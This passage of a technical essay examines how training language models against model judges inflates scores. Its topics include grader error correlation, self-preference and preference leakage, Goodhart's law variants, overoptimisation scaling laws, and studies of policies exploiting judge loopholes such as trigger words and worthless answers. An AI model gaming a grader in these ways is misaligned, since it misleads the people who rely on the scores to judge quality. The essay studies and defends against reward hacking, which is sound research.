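Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did, even though their designers had more time to tune against the old set. If fitting were the main cause of the drop, later models should have lost the most. The best CIFAR-10 model beat an early neural network by 9.9 points on the old images and by 18.0 on the new ones. Across all models, each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking hardly changed. The difficulty of the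 new images explains the drop better. When Recht and colleagues chose the images that the largest share of annotators had matched to their label, the ImageNet models scored about 2 points higher than on the original set. Their experiment can't rule out a fixed penalty that affects every model equally.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of difficulty by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see only their public score until the competition ends, so the gap between the two scores estimates how far they have overfitted. Of 34 competitions scored by accuracy, only one showed a large gap across all submissions, and its organisers had not split the data cleanly at random. Among the top tenth of submissions in the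 four largest of these competitions, the gap was at most about 1 point. There were more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, but they were small.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why reusing a test set may cause little overfitting. People may act only on clear improvements, which are the only ones Blum and Hardt's leaderboard reports. Competing models may also be so similar that thousands of submissions amount to far fewer independent attempts, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes. Recht and colleagues found some evidence of this similarity, since their CIFAR-10 models shared many errors, but they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

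### A score for every response

The contestants in these studies got much less feedback than a policy gets in training. The busiest of the accuracy competitions received 35,247 submissions in total, and each returned a single public score for the whole test set. Ye and colleagues scored four responses to each of 4,000 prompts in each of ten passes, or 160,000 responses in total. With about 11 criteria per prompt, the judge returned close to 1.8 million verdicts. Bhattarai and colleagues scored 2,048 responses at every training step, so after 18 steps their policy had received more scores than all the contestants in that Kaggle competition combined. A contestant also has to interpret each score and decide what to try next, whereas GRPO uses the scores directly to update the weights.

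This reply needs a qualification, because most of the feedback in training concerns the training prompts. If the test prompts are new, even a million verdicts on the training prompts can't reveal which test questions happen to suit the policy. For that kind of error, the Kaggle and ImageNet results are reassuring, and the supporters of open training are right that new prompts are enough. But the policy also learns from the verdicts what the judge wrongly accepts, and new prompts don't correct that error.

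Neither study could have detected this kind of error. An image classifier outputs a label, which a program checks against a stored label, so there is no judge to exploit. The nearest equivalent would be a consistent mistake by the human annotators, which a classifier could learn from the training images. But Recht and colleagues deliberately copied the original labelling process, so a classifier that had learned such a mistake would probably have been rewarded for it on the new test too. Testing a policy on new prompts with its training judge would likewise miss any errors in the judge that the policy had learned to exploit.

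Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench and had three stronger models grade it on separate test prompts, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The training reward rose while the panel's scores fell. Mahmoud and colleagues have measured similar harm. Yet in Fan and Yoon's main results, GRPO raised the same model's accuracy score on HealthBench Hard, with GPT-5.5 as the only grader. Whether rubric training helped seems to have depended on which models graded the result and what they counted.

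When the test prompts are new, a higher score shows that the policy has learned a general ability to write answers that such rubrics reward and the judge accepts. A policy that had only memorised its training conversations would fail the test. The score doesn't show that physicians or an unrelated judge would see the same improvement. Ye and colleagues' score of 0.500 therefore means that a fairly small model, trained on 4,000 conversations with rubrics, learned to satisfy the same group of physicians' criteria on harder questions, as judged by GPT-4.1. It doesn't mean that the model gives better medical advice than GPT-5, which scored lower but had not been through that training.

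## The case for graders whose errors are independent

Supporters of independent graders care most about whether the grader used for reporting makes the same mistakes as the training judge. If it does, those mistakes will go undetected even when the test prompts are new and the grader is kept hidden during training. For example, if the training judge accepts generic advice as the answer to a specific question, the policy learns to give generic advice, and a hidden grader with the same weakness will score the change as an improvement.

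A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a response has true quality $q$. The training judge gives it $q + e_T$ and the reporting grader gives it $q + e_R$, where the errors $e_T$ and $e_R$ are normally distributed, like $q$, and unrelated to it. A developer keeps the responses that the training judge scores highest, which raises the average training score by $g$. The reporting grader's average then rises by

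$$g\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q+e_T)} + g\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e_T,e_R)}{\mathrm{Var}(q+e_T)}$$

The first term in the formula is the real improvement, and the second is inflation. Suppose quality and both errors have equal variance, and the training score rises by 10 points. True quality then rises by 5. If a grader's errors are independent of the training judge's, it reports a rise of 5 on average. If they correlate at 0.6, it reports 8, and if they are identical, it reports 10. The formula has no term for secrecy. The model covers only a choice among existing responses, so experiments that train a policy and then change the judge are a more realistic test.

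We can't tell how many errors two graders share from how well they agree. In this example, graders with independent errors still correlate at 0.5 because both respond to quality. The two counselling judges that Yan and colleagues compared correlated moderately, so they could share many errors or few. Finding out requires knowing the right verdict for at least some of the responses.

### Metric interference

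Machine translation researchers met this problem early, because they use automatic metrics both to improve systems and to rank them. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) use the term *metric interference* for using the same metric, or related ones, to both shape and evaluate a system. In one experiment, they had a model write 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence and selected the one with the highest score from COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings. They then compared the selected translations with the model's default output.

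| Metric | Type | Default output | Chosen by COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | Neural | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| XCOMET | Neural | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | Neural | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| chrF | Shared character sequences | 43.23 | 39.75 |
| BLEU | Shared word sequences | 44.46 | 40.21 |

Scores also improved on most of the other neural metrics but clearly declined on both overlap metrics. Neural metrics often have similar architectures and training data, so they can share biases that people don't have.

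Human ratings from a 2024 translation competition suggest that some of the improvement was illusory. One system, which used COMET to choose its translations, came first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic ranking, but human raters disagreed with that ranking. The organisers had built it from two other neural metrics, but leaving COMET out was not enough to prevent the disagreement.

Pombal and colleagues then measured how well each metric matched human preferences in comparisons involving this system, on a scale where 1 is perfect. COMET, the compromised metric, scored 0.828 and the neural alternatives scored about 0.82, so replacing it with a similar metric gained nothing. But chrF, which works very differently, scored only 0.596, which shows that a grader with independent errors is not much use if it makes too many of them.

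*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) follows this advice. It reserves one fixed metric for choosing translations and evaluates them with five others, plus human ratings for English to Japanese. Three of the five are neural, so most of the independence comes from the overlap metrics and the human ratings.

Researchers who build search engines have a similar worry, which they call circularity. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) explain in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* that a language model used to judge whether documents are relevant to a query can also rank them, so the judge may confirm its own ranking. The same concern applies when a judge evaluates a ranker that learned from that judge's verdicts.

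These warnings have been slow to reach people who train language models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object, since both take text and return a score meant to match human judgment. Yet separate communities study them under different names. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field per year, fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Gehrmann also tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on a reward-model benchmark. The metric beat GPT-4o on translations into German and Chinese but lost on translations into English.

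Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but not merge, because of Goodhart's law. If everyone builds reward models and metrics from the same few models and benchmarks, optimising one will distort the other. Gehrmann's own results include a hint of this. When language models judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, none matched the human labels more than 74% of the time, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time.

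### Where shared errors come from

The simplest case is a model that grades its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), GPT-4 preferred its own text in 59% of comparisons and the alternative in 18%, and gave no clear preference in the rest. After GPT-3.5 was trained on 500 examples to recognise its own summaries, it preferred them 85% of the time, up from 30%.

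A strong model might prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified. Letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the unjustified preference.

Better answers can't explain all of this self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked only at criteria that a program could check and that a response had failed. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the response was their own. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

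*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank a medical judge gave its own answer with the rank outside judges gave it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. The bias remained in seven of eight judges without the rubric, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much, so switching to another model from the training judge's family would probably not help.

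A judge can also favour a model that merely learned from its text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had several large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, without using any judge's scores, and then had the larger models compare the students. Their leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student. If the students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, while the other judge gives that student about 38%.

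| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Judges could not reliably recognise their students' writing, yet a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. Style seems to account for much of the judges' preference for their own students. When another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic habits, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

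GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage when paired with each other. The score only detects differences between two judges, so they may have had no bias towards their students or may have shared the same bias.

Leakage of this kind can happen before adaptation begins. If a company trained the starting model on GPT-4.1's text, GPT-4.1 may favour the policy even if nobody used it during adaptation. Comparing the policy with its own starting model would cancel much of this bias, but comparing it with another company's model would not.

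Models with no known connection also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models that shared a developer or an architecture overlapped more. More accurate models also overlapped more, even after controlling for developer and architecture. A judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right, so the judges in this study overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

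Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity while allowing for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. If $c_{obs}$ is the agreement between two models and $c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, the similarity is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

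The similarity measure is 0 when two models agree no more than independence would produce, and 1 when they agree completely. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After controlling for the models' true accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

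This evidence is correlational, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities. Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, independent graders will become harder to find just as people rely on them more.

Two graders can also share errors through the material they read. In *SeenRef*, Jung and An (2026) trained adapters, which are small add-on networks, to imitate the style of individual Korean Wikipedia contributors from up to eight comments each. Claude judges then read three comments by a contributor and chose between the output of that person's adapter and the output of someone else's. They chose the right person's adapter 75.4% of the time when it had been trained on those three comments, and 63.4% when it had not. The 12-point difference has a 95% interval of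 about 4 to 20 points.

GPT-6.1 Sol showed a similar drop, from 85.9% to 70.7%. Gemini 4 Argon's drop of 3.3 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Training used no judge's scores, although one of the Claude models had written the lists of points that the adapters learned to turn back into comments. Keeping the judges' scores out of training therefore did not protect the result. Memorisation doesn't fully explain the effect. With an automatic scorer, adapters that reproduced their training text in 1.7% of cases had the same estimated inflation as those that did so in 95.5%. Jung and An detected no inflation for adapters trained on 32 comments. They did not run a human evaluation.

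An official rubric can be a shared source of error in the same way. If it leaves out something important, every judge that follows it will overlook the same thing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of software that writes up a doctor's notes and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric has no criterion for follow-up instructions, replacing the judge won't reveal the omission.

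### Choosing an independent grader

Supporters of this view recommend human ratings, checks that a program can run, or a grader built differently. Program checks are the easiest to defend, because a unit test isn't affected by writing style. But they cover only part of what matters. A program can check the arithmetic of a dose, but a reader has to judge whether a note records what was important in a visit.

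For clinical systems, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the changed system with the old one on sealed cases. The assessors should have had no part in developing the judge or choosing the changed system, and they shouldn't know which system wrote a response or how the judge scored it. Hiding the scores matters because people are easily swayed. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

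Even blinded human raters may share some errors with a judge, particularly if the judge was trained on human preferences. For example, a confident tone can mislead both. Gehrmann cites evidence that reinforcement learning can produce mistakes that are harder for people to detect, so human raters need the time and source material to check what they read.

Building a grader differently is the least certain way to make its errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, with three ordinary language-model judges. The test used 5,003 rubric verdicts that people had also made, some of them from HealthBench. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if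 their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

Part of this overlap could come from the human labels, if the raters followed conventions that no judge knew about. Even so, a different architecture or company name is poor evidence of independence. Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison is a better test, and a developer could run it before choosing a reporting grader. The developer would use human verdicts to find the cases that the training judge got wrong, then count how often the candidate grader repeats the error.

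A panel of judges helps with errors that only one judge makes. Pombal, Rei and Martins found that a panel reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a paediatric evaluation in which panels of different models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did.

### Cost and noise

The usual objection is that human grading is too expensive and inconsistent. A model judge is at least cheap and consistent, while experts disagree a great deal, as physicians did over HealthBench's consensus criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered.

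But consistency doesn't help if the judge is consistently wrong. Suppose each human rating is very noisy, with a random error of 30 points on a 100-point scale. If people rate 1,000 responses from the old policy and 1,000 from the new one, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and four times as many ratings would halve it. In the earlier example, the grader with correlated errors overstated the improvement by 3 points. More verdicts from that grader would make its estimate more precise but would not remove the 3-point error.

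An independent grader also costs less than it first appears to, because only the published result needs one. Ye and colleagues scored 160,000 responses during training but tested on 1,000 prompts. Researchers can keep using a cheap judge for training and have people grade a sample of the test responses.

A modest number of human judgments can also train a grader. Gienapp and colleagues fine-tuned a separate small ranking model for each search topic on one person's relevance judgments, so that it learned that person's idea of relevance. About 128 judgments per topic were enough to make comparisons between search engines more reliable than they are under the usual practice of counting unjudged documents as irrelevant.

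Doing this for each of the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench Hard would take 128,000 judgments, which is probably too many. The 34 consensus criteria are a more realistic target. If 128 judgments were enough for each, the total would be about 4,400, and physicians have already judged 29,511 such cases. Rao and Callison-Burch's findings make it uncertain whether the resulting classifiers would avoid the language models' mistakes, but researchers could check this against the same physician verdicts.

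## How optimising against a grader inflates its score

Optimising against any grader's score usually raises the score more than it raises quality. This happens even without training, when a developer only uses the grader to choose the best of several responses.

### Choosing the best of 16 responses

Suppose a policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, and a developer keeps the one a judge scores highest. This is *best-of-n* sampling with $n = 16$. As in the earlier model of two graders, the judge's score is $s = q + e$, where the true quality $q$ and the error $e$ are independent and normally distributed. Here each has mean 0 and variance 1.

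The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the highest of 16 scores is on average about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

On average, half of this 2.5 is quality and half is error, because $q$ and $e$ have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way. The chosen response has a true quality of about 1.25, and the judge overrates it by another 1.25. A random choice would have had a quality of 0 on average, and a perfect judge would have chosen a response of quality 1.77. Using this judge therefore improves quality, but the score rises by twice as much as quality does.

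Now a second judge scores the chosen response. Its error $e'$ also has variance 1 and correlates with the first judge's error at $r$. If the errors are jointly normal,

$$e' = r\,e + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,u$$

where $u$ is independent of both $q$ and $e$. The first judge's choice has no connection with $u$, which still averages 0. The average of $e$ is now 1.25, so the average of $e'$ is $1.25r$, and the second judge's score is on average

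$$1.25 + 1.25r = 1.25(1+r)$$

As $r$ rises from 0 to 1, the second judge's score rises from the true 1.25 to the full 2.5.

The formula also applies when the same judge grades twice. If half the variance of its error is random from one call to the next and half comes from a stable preference, the two errors correlate at 0.5 and the second score averages about 1.9. The preference still inflates the second score, but the random error from the first call does not.

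| Responses to choose from | First judge's score | True quality | Second judge's score if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.84 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.67 |

Averaging several judges helps less than one might hope. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse best-of-n selection by a panel. If each of $m$ judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors correlate at $\rho$ on average, the error of the panel's mean score has variance

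$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,\rho\right)$$

In the best-of-16 example, five judges with independent errors would reduce the inflation from 1.25 to 0.32. If their errors correlated at 0.6, the inflation would fall only to 0.93 with five judges and to 0.84 with an unlimited number.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose every judge overrates confident answers by the same amount. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were that much better. An outside measure of quality, such as human ratings, could reveal the error, but random noise in that measure will also look like an error common to all the judges.

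### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In the best-of-16 example, true quality keeps rising as the score rises, so choosing by score never does harm, but the score exaggerates the improvement. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this *regressional* Goodhart and describes three other ways a measure can fail, some of which can do harm.

The regressional kind occurs whenever a measure is imperfect, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Anyone who knows how large the errors are can correct for this by discounting the score, by half in the best-of-16 example.

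*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces cases unlike those in which people observed the link between measure and goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model trained only on answers that got better as they got longer. The model learns to score longer answers higher at any length, so a policy trained on its scores keeps adding words long after they have stopped helping. Discounting the score can't fix this, since the old data contain no information about how the measure behaves in the new range.

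In *causal* Goodhart, the optimiser raises the measure while bypassing the reason it correlates with the goal. For example, longer answers may usually be better because informative answers take more words. A policy that learns to write longer answers without adding information then raises its score without improving its answers.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with a different aim games the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues thought the versions of GPT-3 they used were too weak to game a measure deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

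Whether heavy optimisation is useless or harmful also depends on how common very large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove this for a general measure and goal. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply the idea to training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting model. If large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach ever higher true quality. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning enormous ones occasionally occur, some policies can earn an unlimited score while being no better than the starting model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails.

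A rubric score can't exceed 1, which rules out enormous errors but gives little protection. If the judge awards full marks to some worthless response, a policy that always produces that response gets the highest possible score.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Let $J_{true}(\pi)$ and $J_{proxy}(\pi)$ be the average true and proxy rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

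$$J_{proxy}(\pi) < J_{proxy}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the score but make the results worse. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the proxy can lower the number of clean rooms. If it rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable.

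Almost every proxy is hackable once a policy can choose at random between ways of behaving. The proof starts with a useful proxy that is assumed to be unhackable, one policy that is best under both rewards, and one that is worst under both. A mixture follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise, so both of its average rewards rise steadily with $\lambda$. Any other policy earns the same true reward as the mixture with some $\lambda = \alpha$, and the same proxy reward as the mixture with some $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, a mixture halfway between them earns more than that policy on one reward and less on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. So $\alpha$ must equal $\beta$ for every policy, and the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only other unhackable proxy gives every policy the same reward,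 which makes it useless for training. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to any set of policies that includes all the small variations on one of them.

The same paper also presents a theorem that, for a finite list of policies such as 30 saved checkpoints, an unhackable proxy with a different ranking always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' behaviour varies along a single line, because a reward can then only rank them in one order, in the reverse order, or all equal. GRPO changes probabilities by small amounts in many directions, so the earlier paper's first result is more relevant to training.

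A model judge is hackable under this definition if it ever ranks two policies wrongly, so the definition can't separate good judges from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict and point out that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments in which optimising a flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. Whether hacking occurs in practice depends on how far the optimisation goes and which errors it encounters.

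### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how true reward changes as a policy optimises a proxy. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the source of true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used most of these to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

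They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them than the old one did. For best-of-n it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.84 for the best of 16. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and true reward measured from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results well:

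$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are positive and differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

All the improvement has disappeared at $d = a/b$, twice as far from the start. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at

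$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R^* = b\,d^*$$

The improvement disappears at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak. Reinforcement learning therefore declines more slowly after its peak, relative to the distance from the start to the peak. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The best-of-16 example explains the first part of the curve. When the number of responses $n$ is large, the KL divergence is close to $\log n$ and the highest of $n$ normal draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so true quality rises in proportion to $d$, like the term $a\,d$. If regressional Goodhart were the only problem, the curve would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and so most of $b$, to extremal Goodhart, because the policy moves towards responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

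The best-of-n formula, chosen using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, also correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their errors did less damage. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence worked like stopping early and didn't improve the true reward at any given distance. Since reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, $d$ is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

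The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgment. Both it and the proxies are GPT-3 models, so they may share errors that people don't make. A rise in the gold score caused by those errors would look like a real improvement, so a decline in the gold score is more convincing than a rise.

Later work confirmed that true quality often rises and then falls, but the formula is less certain. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. Their policies wrote summaries, which GPT-4 compared with summaries written by people. The share that GPT-4 preferred rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point, and many runs with a loose KL constraint performed best after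 a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the proxy, for which the 2022 study had found no clean formula. They prove that if true rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the improvement can't exceed

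$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The first limit, $\sqrt{2K}$, accounts for the early rise in proportion to $d$. The second follows because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and contain no information about the rest, so the proxy can at most find the best of those. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the start can't help and may do harm.

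With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n up to 8,192, the peak true reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, as increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing responses, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for policies in training. The law also doesn't apply directly to a general language model that follows a rubric, because such a model has no comparable $M$.

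*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) comes closer to that case because its judges are language models that choose the better of two stories, some after reasoning and others immediately. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold judge and rated policies by Elo, the chess rating system. When a trained 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge supplied the reward, a policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained with an untrained judge of the same size was at 542 after the same number of steps.

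The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but the judges that answered without reasoning first produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. The evidence that reasoning itself makes a judge a worse reward is weaker. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold judge also answers without reasoning first, so it may share errors with the non-reasoning judges. A smaller check with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

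### Which judge errors training finds

A grader's accuracy is a poor guide to how much optimisation will inflate its score, because accuracy counts all errors equally, while a policy can learn to exploit only errors that recur. If a grader reverses its verdict at random, no feature of a response makes the mistake more likely, so the policy has nothing to exploit. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty rewards and conclude that random errors mostly slow training down. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards.

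Errors that a policy can trigger are far more damaging. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers built a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger at the start and how much more reward it got by using it.

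Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this idea into a prediction that a developer can make before training. They studied 14 known patterns of worthless output that model judges sometimes accept as correct answers to mathematics problems. For each pattern they measured the policy's *propensity*, the share of its responses that show the pattern, and the judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. They multiplied propensity, false-positive rate and the number of responses per training step to get the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

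For example, with 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy produces 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. One that the policy produces 4% of the time and the judge accepts 40% of the time has an exposure of 4.1. The policy should exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge is much better at rejecting it.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced any of the patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added them through a short round of fine-tuning, in amounts unrelated to how readily each judge accepted them. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. They counted a pattern as exploited when the rate of wrong answers that used it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

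In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within the 300 training steps. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation, as one would expect if a pattern must be rewarded a few hundred times before it is exploited.

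Lyu and colleagues also predicted, before each of ten further runs, which pattern would be exploited first, and they were right in nine. In their experiments too, higher accuracy did not prevent exploitation. A judge that was right 97.9% of the time was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, which was right 93.3% of the time, was exploited in only one.

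All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy solved in only one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it solved in five to seven, there were none. GRPO's advantage formula suggests why. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, giving 1 to each of those and 0 to the others. The mean reward is $q$, and the standard deviation, with 7 in the denominator of the variance, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. The advantage of an accepted response is then

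$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts one response in eight, that response has an advantage of 2.5, compared with only 0.5 for each accepted response if it accepts six. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. A worthless response that fooled the judge therefore received about 2.6 times as large an advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one.

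Easy problems offer a second kind of protection, because honest attempts there succeed more often than many of the tricks do. On average, GRPO reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. If $f$ is the pattern's false-positive rate and $q_0$ is the average acceptance rate, the pattern's expected advantage is approximately

$$\frac{f - q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

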